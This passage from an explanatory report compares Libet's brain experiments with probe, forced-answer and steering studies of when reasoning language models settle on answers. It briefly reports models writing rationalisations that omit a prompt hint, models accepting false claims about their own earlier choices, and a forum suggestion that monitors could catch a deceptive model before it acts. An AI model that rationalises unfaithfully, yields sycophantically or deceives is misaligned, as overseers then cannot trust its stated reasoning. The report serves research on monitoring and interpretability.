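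"Performative" also suggests more than these methods can show. The monitor had instructions to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly favoured an option, which explains some of its delay. A model that goes through the options again may also be checking an answer it already favours.

Difficulty also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The best probe's average accuracy rose from 55% in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, to 73% in the one with 32 billion, compared with 88% in DeepSeek-R1 itself. A larger model can presumably recall answers that a smaller one has to work out. (Many of the probes on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models failed to train properly, so those figures may be too low.)

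In the same two models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer can reflect whatever the model is working through at that moment. If so, a single forced answer may reflect only a temporary step in the reasoning.

### How often the answer changes

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, dealt with this by forcing an answer after every sentence. They tested four Qwen3 models, and GPT-OSS 20B at two levels of reasoning effort. Answers often flipped briefly, about twice per question on multiple choice and more on mathematics, so they counted a change only if the new answer lasted for several sentences. Suppose the forced answers run C, C, B, C, D, D, D, D. The answer changes three times, but only the change from C to D lasts.

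The table gives the share of questions on which the answer never changed in this sense, from before the first sentence to the end.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Range across all models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 99% | 96–100% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 59–73% |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 63–100% |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 24% | 13–38% |

Datta and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B changes its answer on only 32% of queries, though a plain average of the four tasks gives 37%. Any such average depends on the mix of tasks, and the rate varies widely between them. The model almost never changed its choice of tool but changed its answer on three in four mathematics questions, so "decide early" is a good description of its tool choices but a poor one of its mathematics.

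The table also helps explain why GPT-OSS 20B's tool calls were easier to predict before it reasoned than its answers to logic and sports questions. In Datta and colleagues' tests, whether a model kept its first answer seems to have depended more on the task than on the model. GPT-OSS 20B kept its first choice of tool on at least 96% of requests but its first numeric answer on no more than 15% of problems.

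Qwen3-4B wrote another 760 tokens on average after its answer last changed. That figure appears to exclude questions on which the answer never changed, because including them would put nearly all the reasoning about tools after the last change, and the reported share is 57%. On harder tests, including GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, answers changed more often, but between 32% and 67% of the reasoning still came after the last change.

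### Forecasts with nothing to work out

A model can settle on an answer early even when the question is hard. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events from a question and, usually, a few articles. They forced it to answer without reasoning and compared the result with its most common answer after reasoning. The two matched on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of questions that differed from its training data. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same with and without reasoning.

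Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. Their conclusion is fair for about two-thirds of the questions, but the answers differed on the rest. Random sampling, rather than reasoning, may explain some of those differences.

Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and made the model more committed to the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Usually the right answer was not among the candidates the model had considered at the start, so the low correction rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model resists changing its answer. If the articles lack the information needed for a forecast, longer reasoning can't supply it.

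The researchers could partly tell these cases apart in advance. They took the eight likeliest forced answers, with probabilities $p_i$, and measured how spread out they were with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{8} p_i \ln p_i.$$

The entropy of the model's probabilities for the eight possible answers before reasoning is 0 if one answer has all the probability and about 2.08 if all eight are equally likely. After reasoning, the model was right on about 56% of questions in the lowest-entropy third, compared with 13% in the highest-entropy third. An answer that hasn't settled before the reasoning may therefore be one that the model can't work out at all.

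### Answers that need every step

The clearest examples of answers that settle late come from problems the model can't solve in one go. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes one called Parity, which asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In the sequence 4, 7, 7, 2, 7, the count of 7s is odd after the second digit, even after the third, and odd again after the last. Any further 7 would flip the answer, so a partial count doesn't settle it.

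Xu and colleagues trained a small network to predict a model's final answer from its activations at each token. For a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on their tasks, the network's accuracy on Parity stayed around 50%, the level of guessing, until the model counted the last digit, and then rose above 90%. In another task, the model had to say whether two points in a set of arrows lay on the same loop. The network could predict the answer only after the model had traced a complete path or loop. Results were similar for Qwen3-32B, which they had not trained on these tasks.

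Since single-token probes missed most of what the attention probe found in DeepSeek-R1, Xu and colleagues' network might also have missed an answer spread over several tokens. But when the researchers made models answer these problems without reasoning, accuracy was close to chance too. This is good evidence that the models did not have the answer at the start, although it doesn't rule out that they reached it partway through their reasoning, earlier than the network detected it.

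On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the network detected a rough early signal, which Xu and colleagues attribute to pattern matching. Its predictions on these questions still became stable only near the end. Parity and the loop task are artificial tasks that researchers chose because models struggle to do them in a single step. Results on them show that answers can settle late, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

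### Comparing probes with the text

The decision also became readable late in a more ordinary task, deciding whether to speak in a conversation. In *Why2Speak*, probes a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning did not clearly beat the text-only baseline, but the probe at the end reached an AUC of 0.976.

Other information was available much earlier. Before the reasoning began, a probe could identify with 51% accuracy which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy had dropped to 34%. So the model seems to have represented what kind of help was needed before it decided what to do.

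The late rise is less certain than the jump to 0.976 suggests. It comes from only 196 examples, and the probe was tested at only four points in the reasoning, so the decision may have become readable anywhere in the last quarter. By then the model may also have written its conclusion, in which case a classifier that read the reasoning might do as well as the probe. The baseline used only the prompt, so it doesn't test this. The main test also used three-line versions of the conversations, and in complete conversations the early probe did modestly beat the baseline.

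The comparison with filler showed that the first half of the reasoning also affected the decision, even though the probe found little at the halfway point. The text must have been moving the model toward its decision before the probe could predict it.

Boppana and colleagues do not compare their probes with a text-only classifier, so we can't tell how well the wording of the questions alone predicts the answers. They did train a probe on random labels, and its accuracy of only 28% shows that the probe could not simply learn any set of answers it was given. Their forced answers avoid the problem of question wording because the model itself produces them. The agreement between the two methods on MMLU is therefore better evidence of early answers than the probe's accuracy alone.

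### What makes an answer settle early

Answers tend to settle early when the model can recall them or match them to the prompt in a single step, as it can when one tool obviously suits a request. They tend to settle late when each step depends on the result of the one before, as in counting and much of mathematics. Difficulty alone is a poor guide, because a question can be hard for lack of information, as the forecasts were. (In the donation experiment, too, the early signal depended on the kind of choice.)

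Training can also make a decision readable earlier. *Why2Speak* trained Qwen3-8B to choose between speaking and staying silent without reasoning first. A probe on the prompt then predicted its choice with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text alone. The decision was now readable before the model wrote any text, whereas on the same task with reasoning it had become readable only at the end of the reasoning. With reasoning switched back on, this model made worse decisions than the original model did with reasoning.

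The Libet argument's premise that deliberation does not produce the choice therefore has some support for tool choices and easy recall. It fails for Parity, where the model can't get the answer without the reasoning steps, and looks doubtful for most of the mathematics problems.

### Whether later text can still change the answer

A model's answer can change even after it appears settled. Boppana and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 what a line of code would print in Python 3. The probe favoured the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence reached 90% after the model had gone through the options. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions and corrected itself in the text. The probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

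Stopping the reasoning early helps estimate how much such corrections matter. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. (Their abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.) Datta and colleagues used a probe to judge whether the current answer would last, and saved about 500 tokens per question on Qwen3-4B while losing less than 2% in accuracy. The later reasoning therefore adds a little accuracy overall. It may change more answers than these figures suggest, because it can also turn right answers wrong, which partly cancels out the corrections.

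Apparent second thoughts in the model's reasoning are only a rough guide to when this happens. Gemini marked the steps at which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. On MMLU, these made up 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% in the other responses. A rate about twice as high is a much weaker result than the paper's abstract reports, which is that these steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction.

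It is also unclear whether a written second thought causes a change or reflects one that has already happened. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as at other times, which suggests that the shift came first. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, and in GPT-OSS the written second thoughts tended to come before the shift. Boppana and colleagues found that the results depended substantially on the window and on how they defined a shift.

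A model may use its reasoning to check an answer even if the answer doesn't change. To find out whether it does, researchers need cases in which the first answer is wrong. In Sarfati and colleagues' study, reasoning rarely corrected the model's wrong forecasts, but the model usually lacked the facts it needed. Mathematics problems would be a fairer test, because the model can find an error by redoing the calculation. In Cox and colleagues' experiment, edited reasoning overturned answers that had been correct, which shows that the text keeps some influence but not that the model uses it to check for mistakes.

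## Whether a readable answer is a decision

Suppose a model is working out who took a book and writes, "It could be Tom, but Tom was away, so it was Rosa." Just before the first "Tom", the model's activations must carry that name, because the model uses them to produce the next word. A probe there could read "Tom" very accurately, although the model is about to reject him. Just before "Rosa", a similar probe would read "Rosa", and a researcher looking for the final answer would count that as a success, even though the probe may have detected only the next word.

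In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a preprint dated November 2026, Hyojung Han, Jongmin Kim and Seung-Hun Jeon try to separate the two. The next word is especially easy to read at a model's last layer, where each possible next token $v$ gets a score

$$s_v = \mathbf{u}_v \cdot \mathbf{x}.$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the list of activations and $\mathbf{u}_v$ is a fixed list of weights for that token. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum of the activations, so it can predict the next word just by learning similar weights. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that whatever a linear probe can read from these activations is also available to the step that produces the word.

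### Two probes at the same position

Han, Kim and Jeon built DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which a model follows rules to reach one of several candidates. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, wrote out its reasoning and solved 98.7% of 1,040 puzzles.

The researchers then found 353 correct runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before naming the right one. They took the activations at the token just before the first wrong name and used them to train two probes of the same design, one to predict the next candidate the model would name and the other to predict its final answer. The next candidate and the final answer were different in all of these runs.

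The probes need different baselines. With $K$ candidates, a guess at the final answer is right with probability $1/K$. The next name is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right one would succeed with probability $1/(K-1)$. The researchers subtract each baseline from the probe's accuracy and compare what is left:

$$\Delta = \left(\text{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\right]\right) - \left(\text{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\right]\right),$$

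where $M$ is the next mention, $F$ is the final answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the puzzles. For Qwen3.5-4B this gives

$$(0.966 - 0.234) - (0.221 - 0.186) \approx 0.70.$$

The table includes two more tests, one with a Llama model and one on logic puzzles about the order of objects. Baselines are in brackets.

| Model and task | Next mention | Final answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 0.696 |
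| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 0.575 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logic puzzles | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 0.511 |

The logic puzzles are weaker evidence because too few runs named a wrong candidate first, so the researchers had to include runs that had already named the right one. The result for Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth appeared at every layer they tested from the 20th up, not just the last.

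They also lined up the correct DecisionDepth runs by the point where the model first named the answer in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe identified the final answer 18.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Someone who looked only at the tokens just before the answer could easily take this rise for a decision forming, much as averaging backward from a movement can make noise look like preparation.

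Two tokens after the model had written the answer, accuracy was back down to 38.9%. The model's decision had presumably not changed, but the model no longer needed to hold the answer at that position because it could look back at it in the text. This is another reason not to take a low score as a sign that the model is undecided.

The main result also casts only limited doubt on other probe studies. These puzzles take several steps, so the model may not yet have had an answer when it named a wrong candidate. The experiment shows that a probe can pick up a strong signal of the next word at such moments, but not that earlier studies mistook this signal for the answer.

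### When the final answer was easier to read

In a second experiment, Han, Kim and Jeon got the opposite result. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU with its reasoning switched on, and used the attention probe from *Reasoning Theater*, which draws on all the tokens so far. They tested the probe at every point in the reasoning where the model's next mention of an option letter came within 64 tokens and differed from its final answer. Both probes had to beat the baseline of always guessing the most common letter.

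Across 467 questions, the probe for the final answer beat that baseline by 62.8 percentage points at layer 22, and the probe for the next letter beat it by 23.0. At layer 31 the margins were 57.6 and 17.3 points. Subtracting the final-answer margin from the next-letter margin, as before, gives gaps of −0.398 and −0.403, so the final answer was now much easier to read than the next letter.

The comparison somewhat favours the final answer, because it stays the same throughout a run while the next letter keeps changing. Always guessing the best single letter for each question would predict the next letter correctly only 57.7% of the time. The size of the difference therefore does not measure how much more information the activations contain about the final answer.

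Still, the probe picked up more than nearby text. Before the model had mentioned any option letter, the probe beat the baseline by 40.2 points. Repeating the last letter mentioned would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was not merely detecting which option was right.

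None of this shows when the model decided. On the 242 questions with test points both before and after the model first mentioned its final answer, the probe's accuracy was 73.1% before that mention and 90.0% after it. The model might have settled some answers early and others late, or it might have leaned toward an answer on most questions while still being able to change it.

It is unclear why the two experiments gave conflicting results, because the model, the task, the probe and the tested positions all changed together. Han, Kim and Jeon tried to cross two models with two tasks, but on DecisionDepth the probes for the next mention failed to learn reliably. They rightly treat this as a failure of the probes rather than as evidence that the information was missing. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU worked at one of the two layers tested, and there too the final answer was easier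 to read, with a gap of −0.356. Since the same model had given the opposite result on DecisionDepth, the choice of model is probably not the main reason for the conflict. The switch to the attention probe or to questions that mostly require recall could be responsible.

### Planted answers and swapped activations

On DecisionDepth, the probe may have scored 22.1% for the final answer only because it was insensitive. To check, the researchers added the right candidate's activations to those the probe was reading. The probe then identified the planted answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength, and 24.9% at about a thirtieth, still above the 22.1% it scored with nothing added.

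So if Qwen3.5-4B's activations carried the final answer in the form the model uses to represent a candidate's name, the signal was very weak. But the model may store an answer in a quite different form, which the test can't detect. On the logic puzzles, the probe missed the answer planted at a tenth of full strength, so its low score there is weak evidence about whether the answer was present.

The researchers also tested whether the signals they had read affect what the model does. They first steered the activations toward a different candidate. To check the method, they steered at the point where the model writes its answer, where an effect should be easiest to get. None of 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from the steering.

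In an exploratory test, researchers replaced the layer-20 activations from just before the model named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random point in the same run. But its final answer changed in only 0.5% of runs, compared with 0.3% with no replacement.

As expected, the swap changed the next word, since those activations have to encode it. The final answer barely changed, which suggests that a candidate can be readable, and even control what the model writes next, without being the model's choice. However, the researchers had not set in advance how small an effect would count as none, and the model may have recovered from the swap by rereading the rest of its text.

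All these results come from one preprint by a team at the company ThakiCloud, and concern models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The team set many of its rules before running the tests but has not made its record of them public. The lack of a public record matters more for the exploratory results than for the main gap, which is very large.

### Other ways to get a good score

A probe may succeed because of what it learned in its own training rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on an older language model, ELMo, to label each word's part of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict those labels, which a probe could learn only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the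 random ones. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real labels was much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

Testing a probe on new questions helps show whether it has merely memorised the training questions. When Han, Kim and Jeon trained larger and larger probes on activations from before the reasoning, accuracy on the training puzzles rose from 30.0% to 95.9%, but on new puzzles it never exceeded 19.3%, against a baseline of 17.6%.

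Testing a probe on new questions does not rule out that it relies on a pattern running through the whole data set. For example, a probe that reads activations from many points in the reasoning could learn that success is more common at some points than others, and predict success from position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this by shuffling the labels among activations from the same position. The real probes all beat their shuffled-label versions, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they had detected more than position.

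The source of the examples can also reveal the answer. In *Why2Speak*, most of the moments for speaking up came from scenarios written for that purpose, while many of the moments for silence came from ordinary background dialogue. A probe could have predicted the answer by telling the two kinds of conversation apart, without detecting any decision, so the researchers compared only examples of the same kind.

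Question difficulty can similarly confound a probe's results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) uses activations to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. Activations from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They still helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones to the same question, a stricter test because the wording is identical.

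Even a probe that passes all these tests may detect information the model never uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For some models, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word representations the models started with. When a model started with random word representations, accuracy fell to 61.4%.

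Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train a probe separately, after the model is finished, so the probe can succeed whether or not the model uses the information the probe finds.

An intervention can test whether the model uses a readable answer, if researchers change the activations in the right place. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does this by transplanting activations from single tokens of a model's reasoning and counting how often the model then answers correctly. Tokens from the first quarter of the reasoning worked best, and success fell with each later quarter. Activations from well before the end can therefore help produce an answer, but this does not show that the model used them that way in the original run.

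### Probes taken before any reasoning

The next-word objection is weak against probes taken before the reasoning starts. When Cox and colleagues read a model's activations at the colon after "step by step", the model was about to produce the first word of its reasoning, not "yes" or "no". That first word might hint at the answer but would not state it. The same is true of the early probes for tool calls.

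The objection does apply to the highest scores in *Why2Speak*. The model trained to decide without reasoning gives its decision in the next token, so the probe's AUC of 0.997 is what we would expect if it were reading the next word. Since that word is the decision, the probe is reading the decision too. The same is true of the AUC of 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, where the model is again about to give its decision.

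Memorising is also not much of a concern for Cox and colleagues' probes, since they only subtract one average from another and were tested on new questions. But the researchers did not compare the probes with a text baseline or intervene at the colon.

The text baseline matters more here than it does later in the reasoning. Activations at the colon depend only on the prompt, so if a model answers the same prompt "yes" on one run and "no" on the next, the probe makes the same prediction both times. It can detect which answer a prompt makes more likely, but not a choice that varies between runs. Researchers therefore can't make the stricter comparison of two answers to the same question at this point, and can only test whether the activations predict the answer better than the words of the prompt do.

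Cox and colleagues kept steering the model while it gave its answer. A better test would replace only the activations at the colon with ones from a question that has the opposite answer. If the final answer stayed the same, that might be because the model can also use information from the rest of the prompt. If the answer changed, researchers could repeat the test with the original reasoning held fixed. An answer that still changed would show that the early signal bypassed the reasoning. If the answer changed only when the model was free to write new reasoning, the early signal would be working through that reasoning, which would make the reasoning part of how the model reached its answer.

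## What the brain and model findings share and where they differ

Several writers have connected Libet's experiment to language models. A forum post, *Large Language Models Live in Time*, makes the closest comparison, though its author labels it "wild brainstorming". The post suggests that models may have something like a readiness potential, because they could represent what they will do long before they write it. Monitors might then use the gap to catch a deceptive model before it acts. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, compares written reasoning with the explanations people invent for their own behaviour. Laserson, in *Can Claude Feel An Injected Thought?*, links Libet to an experiment in which Anthropic injected a concept into Claude's activations and asked whether Claude noticed. Esakkiraja and colleagues ask whether a model thinks first or decides first,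 but do not cite Libet.

None of these works compares the experiments design by design, so the table and most of the argument after it are new to this report.

| Finding | What researchers measured | What "before" means | Baseline | Causal test | Kind of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libet's wrist flicks | Averaged scalp voltage | Before the reported urge | No count of drifts without a flick | None | When to move (arbitrary) |
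| Button presses in a scanner | Patterns of blood-oxygen change | Before the reported decision | Guessing, at 50% | None | Left or right (arbitrary) |
| Charity donations | Averaged scalp voltage | Before the key press | Arbitrary presses by the same people | None | Which cause to fund (deliberate) |
| Cox and colleagues: yes-or-no answers | Activations at the last prompt token | Before the written reasoning | AUC of 0.5, with no text-only classifier | Steering while the model writes | A question with a right answer |
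| Esakkiraja and colleagues: tool calls | Activations just before the reasoning | Before the written reasoning | AUC of 0.5, with no text-only classifier | Steering while the model reads and writes | Whether a tool suits a request |
| Datta and colleagues: forced answers | The answer a model gives when stopped | Before the rest of the reasoning | The model's final answer | Stopping the model is itself an intervention | Tool choice, recall, mathematics |

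The brain studies do not test causation because scalp electrodes and scanners only record brain activity. Other methods can test it. Laserson recounts that the neuroscientist William Newsome changed monkeys' decisions by altering the activity of neurons in their visual cortex. None of the experiments compared here altered the readiness potential in an equivalent way.

### Signals that pass for decisions

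In both brains and language models, researchers found a signal that predicts an outcome, and some readers treated the signal as the decision itself. Cox and colleagues defend a version of this interpretation. They accept that their probes detect concepts such as "implausible" rather than "my answer is A". But they think it reasonable to call such a concept the "pre-committed answer" if it is active and an observer could infer the answer from it.

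That standard seems too weak. A waiter who knows that a customer is allergic to nuts can infer that she won't order the walnut cake, but her allergy is an input to her decision, not the decision itself. A drift toward a threshold, or a signal that a sentence is implausible, could be the same kind of input.

Brain and model studies also share the problem of selecting data by the event the data are meant to explain, though this affects the early model probes least. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) identifies the control Libet lacked, a measure of how often a readiness potential forms without a flick. Suppose a drift came before every flick but also occurred three times as often without one. Averaging backward from the flicks would give the same curve, but only one drift in four would lead to a flick. To account for cancelled movements as well, Rusconi and Valleriani recommend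 experiments in which people choose what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all.

Every prompt has a last token, whatever the model does next, so researchers can read the model's activations at that point in every run without knowing how the run ends. Esakkiraja and colleagues also controlled for false alarms, which Libet's experiment did not, by including runs that ended without a tool call and counting false alarms on those runs against the probe's score.

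The problem can return when researchers look inside the reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* lined up runs by the first mention of the answer and found that the probe's accuracy rose steeply just before it. The researchers also took readings at fixed fractions of the reasoning. The probe identified the final answer 18.1% of the time at the midpoint, about the level of guessing, and 56.9% of the time just before the line with the answer. The late rise therefore does not depend on one way of lining up the runs. But researchers can locate the midpoint only after the model has stopped writing, so this measure is also retrospective.

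In both people and models, something can also overturn the outcome that the early signal predicts. People stopped for a red light after the drift had begun, and models gave up correct answers when researchers edited their reasoning. Cox and colleagues separate the question of whether an answer forms early from whether it can later be overridden. This distinction is reasonable, because a person who has firmly decided to cross the road will still stop for a lorry. These tests show that the outcome could still change, but they can't show how firm the leaning would have been without the intervention.

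### Explanations after an outside push

The most discussed similarity is between the reasons people invent and the reasons models write. Šekrst starts from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work with patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When experimenters showed the word "walk" only to the right half, the patient stood up and walked. The left half, which controls speech, had not received the word, but the patient still confidently explained the action, for example as wanting to get a drink. Gazzaniga calls the system that produces these explanations the interpreter, and thinks everyone has one.

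Šekrst finds the same structure in models that take an answer from a hint in the prompt and write a derivation that never mentions the hint. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) similarly suggests that models may show a "structural analog" of confabulation, but notes that patients who confabulate believe what they say. The studies of hints and steering do not test whether a model believes its explanation, so they show only that models, like these patients, can give false explanations.

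A steered model resembles the walking patient more than it resembles Johansson's participants. The experimenter caused the patient to walk, just as steering causes a tool call, while Johansson's participants chose freely before the experimenters switched the photographs. But a steered model writes its reasons before it acts, and the patient explained the walk only after starting it.

*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) proposes that a model may commit to a hinted answer early and then write a justification for it. The researchers trained probes on activations from before the reasoning to predict which responses would be rationalisations. Accurate predictions would not establish that the model had committed early, because the probe might be detecting that the model cannot answer the question without the hint. That inability would also make rationalisation more likely.

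In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a similar trick on people and models. Fifty people read pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one. On four trials per person, the next page showed the reply they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Wu also had fifteen models choose between replies and explain their choices, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other reply. Nine of the models went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

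### Reasoning that the model reads back

Most of the models did better than the people, probably because each model's first response was still in its input. It could look up what it had chosen and why, while the people had to rely on memory. This is also the largest difference between the two kinds of finding.

To see how much the written reasons helped, Wu repeated the test with models that had given only the letter of their choice. DeepSeek-R1 now accepted the false choice 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also accepted it significantly more often, but six caught nearly every false claim either way, and one showed the opposite pattern. The models that failed still had the letter in their input, so they may have been agreeing with the user rather than lacking a record of their choice. When Wu correctly named a model's choice but pressed the model to change it, the models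 typically did so about 91% of the time. For some models, then, the written reasons seem to make them more likely to keep their choice, as well as providing a record of it.

A W report cannot influence the flick, because people give it afterwards. The proper human counterpart of the chain of thought is therefore what the person was thinking before acting, and Libet's experiment gave people very little to think about.

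Runs that resisted steering leave the role of the reasoning text unclear. When Esakkiraja and colleagues tried to prevent tool calls by Qwen3-4B on one set of requests, 55 of 100 calls still went ahead. In those runs, the average length of the reasoning grew from 208 to 477 tokens. The extra text may have restored the model's original choice after steering, or it may have had no effect because steering would not have changed the choice anyway. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by steering the same runs and stopping the reasoning at its original length. If the calls then disappeared, the extra text had been restoring them.

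Cox and colleagues argue that steering can change a model's answer without first changing its written reasoning, because some steered answers did not follow from that reasoning. But they were still steering the model when it wrote its answer, so an unsteered model's answers may not bypass its reasoning in this way.

### Token order and awareness

Researchers know the order of a model's tokens exactly, which removes the errors of Libet's clock. But token order does not measure elapsed time, as Libet's clock did. *Large Language Models Live in Time* draws on a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to list other units that might suit a model better than hours and minutes, such as tokens in a conversation or single passes through the network. None of these has a fixed relation to clock time. A model can compute one token, wait an hour for a user to reply, and continue from the same text. If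 an answer is readable 700 tokens early, the number of seconds that represents depends on the hardware.

More importantly, the intervals measured in brains and models end in different kinds of events. Libet measured the interval between a brain signal and an experience, as best people could report it, while the probe studies measure the interval between a pattern of activations and written text. Equating the two would require assuming that a model becomes aware of its answer when it writes it down. The probe studies support neither that assumption nor the opposite one, that the model is aware of the answer earlier. Šekrst, who takes the likeness to human self-narration further than most, says explicitly that the argument does not show that models are conscious.

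*A Modular Theory of Subjective Consciousness for Natural and Artificial Minds* (2025) explains Libet's result by supposing that unconscious fluctuations often trigger the movement and that awareness follows once the brain has taken in the movement's sensory effects. The probe studies have no counterpart to this account of awareness because they don't measure when, or whether, a model becomes aware of anything.

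Anthropic's experiment with planted concepts comes a little closer, since it compares what a model reports with a known change inside it. According to Šekrst, some models can identify a planted concept, but they do so unreliably and sometimes report concepts that nobody planted. Wu puts the success rate at 20% for the best models. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can report on its activations, not whether awareness accompanies the report.

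Researchers could get a closer counterpart to the W time by stopping a model at different points and asking whether it has chosen yet. They could then compare its replies with the point after which its forced answers stop changing. The question might itself prompt a choice, as the beeps may have done with people. The result would still show when a report becomes available, not when an experience starts.

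### Easy questions and arbitrary choices

The donation experiment found a clear readiness potential before arbitrary presses and little or none before deliberate ones. Probes and forced answers tend to reveal a model's answer early for easy questions and late for problems that need many steps. These patterns look similar, but they don't establish that early signals belong to choices that need no thought.

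The comparison fails because there are good reasons for the answer to an easy question but none for an arbitrary choice. For example, a sentence that puts an iPhone at the Battle of Iwo Jima contains an anachronism because iPhones didn't exist then. Replacing the iPhone with a field telephone would remove the anachronism and change the right answer. In the arbitrary donation trials, replacing one charity with another gave people no new reason to press either key.

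The right human counterpart of an easy question is an easy deliberate choice, such as donating to a cause that someone much prefers to the alternative. The readiness potential was greatly reduced or absent for such choices, so the two findings are opposite when matched this way. The later paint experiment did find a drift before easy rewarded choices, but that doesn't support the original match either, because it removes the contrast that match depends on.

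This should not be surprising, because the readiness potential at the top of the head indicates that a movement is coming, while the early activations indicate which answer is coming. A better brain counterpart for the activations would be a signal of how much a person values each option, like the activity that Maoz and colleagues assigned to their hypothetical Region X.

An arbitrary choice might be harder to predict from a model's activations than an easy answer. Suppose researchers repeatedly give a model the same prompt, asking it to pick heads or tails, and it picks heads 60% of the time. The activations at the end of the prompt are the same on every run, so a probe on them can do no better than always predicting heads, which is right 60% of the time. Only the random selection of tokens varies, and that happens after those activations are computed. In the accumulator model of the brain,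 by contrast, the random fluctuations are part of the activity that electrodes may pick up, so a recording can contain some trace of them before the person moves.

None of the model experiments in the table included such a choice. Adding a coin-flip prompt would be simple and would show how much of an early signal remains when the model has no reason to prefer an answer.

### Thinking done while reading the question

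By the last token of the prompt, a model has processed the whole question. Each layer can combine information from all the earlier tokens, so the model may have worked something out before it writes a word. Šekrst describes an example from Anthropic's research on Claude. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model produced "Austin". Tracing the computation showed an intermediate step, a representation of Texas, although Texas appeared nowhere in the text and the model wrote out no reasoning.

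An early answer therefore comes before the written deliberation, but not necessarily before all deliberation. A student who knows an exam answer on sight has still thought about the question, even if the steps she writes out don't show how she got there. Cox and colleagues note that a model already confident of its answer would gain little from working it out again. The model could then write its reasoning after settling on an answer, even though it had good grounds for that answer.

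It is less clear whether this processing counts as deliberation. It is limited to a fixed number of layers, and the model can revisit an intermediate result only after writing it down. It may also not involve weighing reasons. A model might call a sentence anachronistic just because "iPhone" and "Iwo Jima" rarely occur together, which would be closer to a reflex.

Researchers could test this with pairs of sentences that share key words but have different answers. For example, a marine photographing the 1945 battle with an iPhone is an anachronism, but a tourist photographing the battlefield with one is not. If the early answer is correct for both sentences across many such pairs, the model has at least taken the relevant facts into account. If the model gives both sentences the same early answer, that answer reflects a shallow association with the shared words, which written reasoning might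 correct.

For some questions, what a model computes while reading can't replace written reasoning. On the artificial puzzles in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, the Llama model answered 17.8% correctly when it had to reply at once, which is the level of guessing, and 51.1% when it could write out its reasoning.

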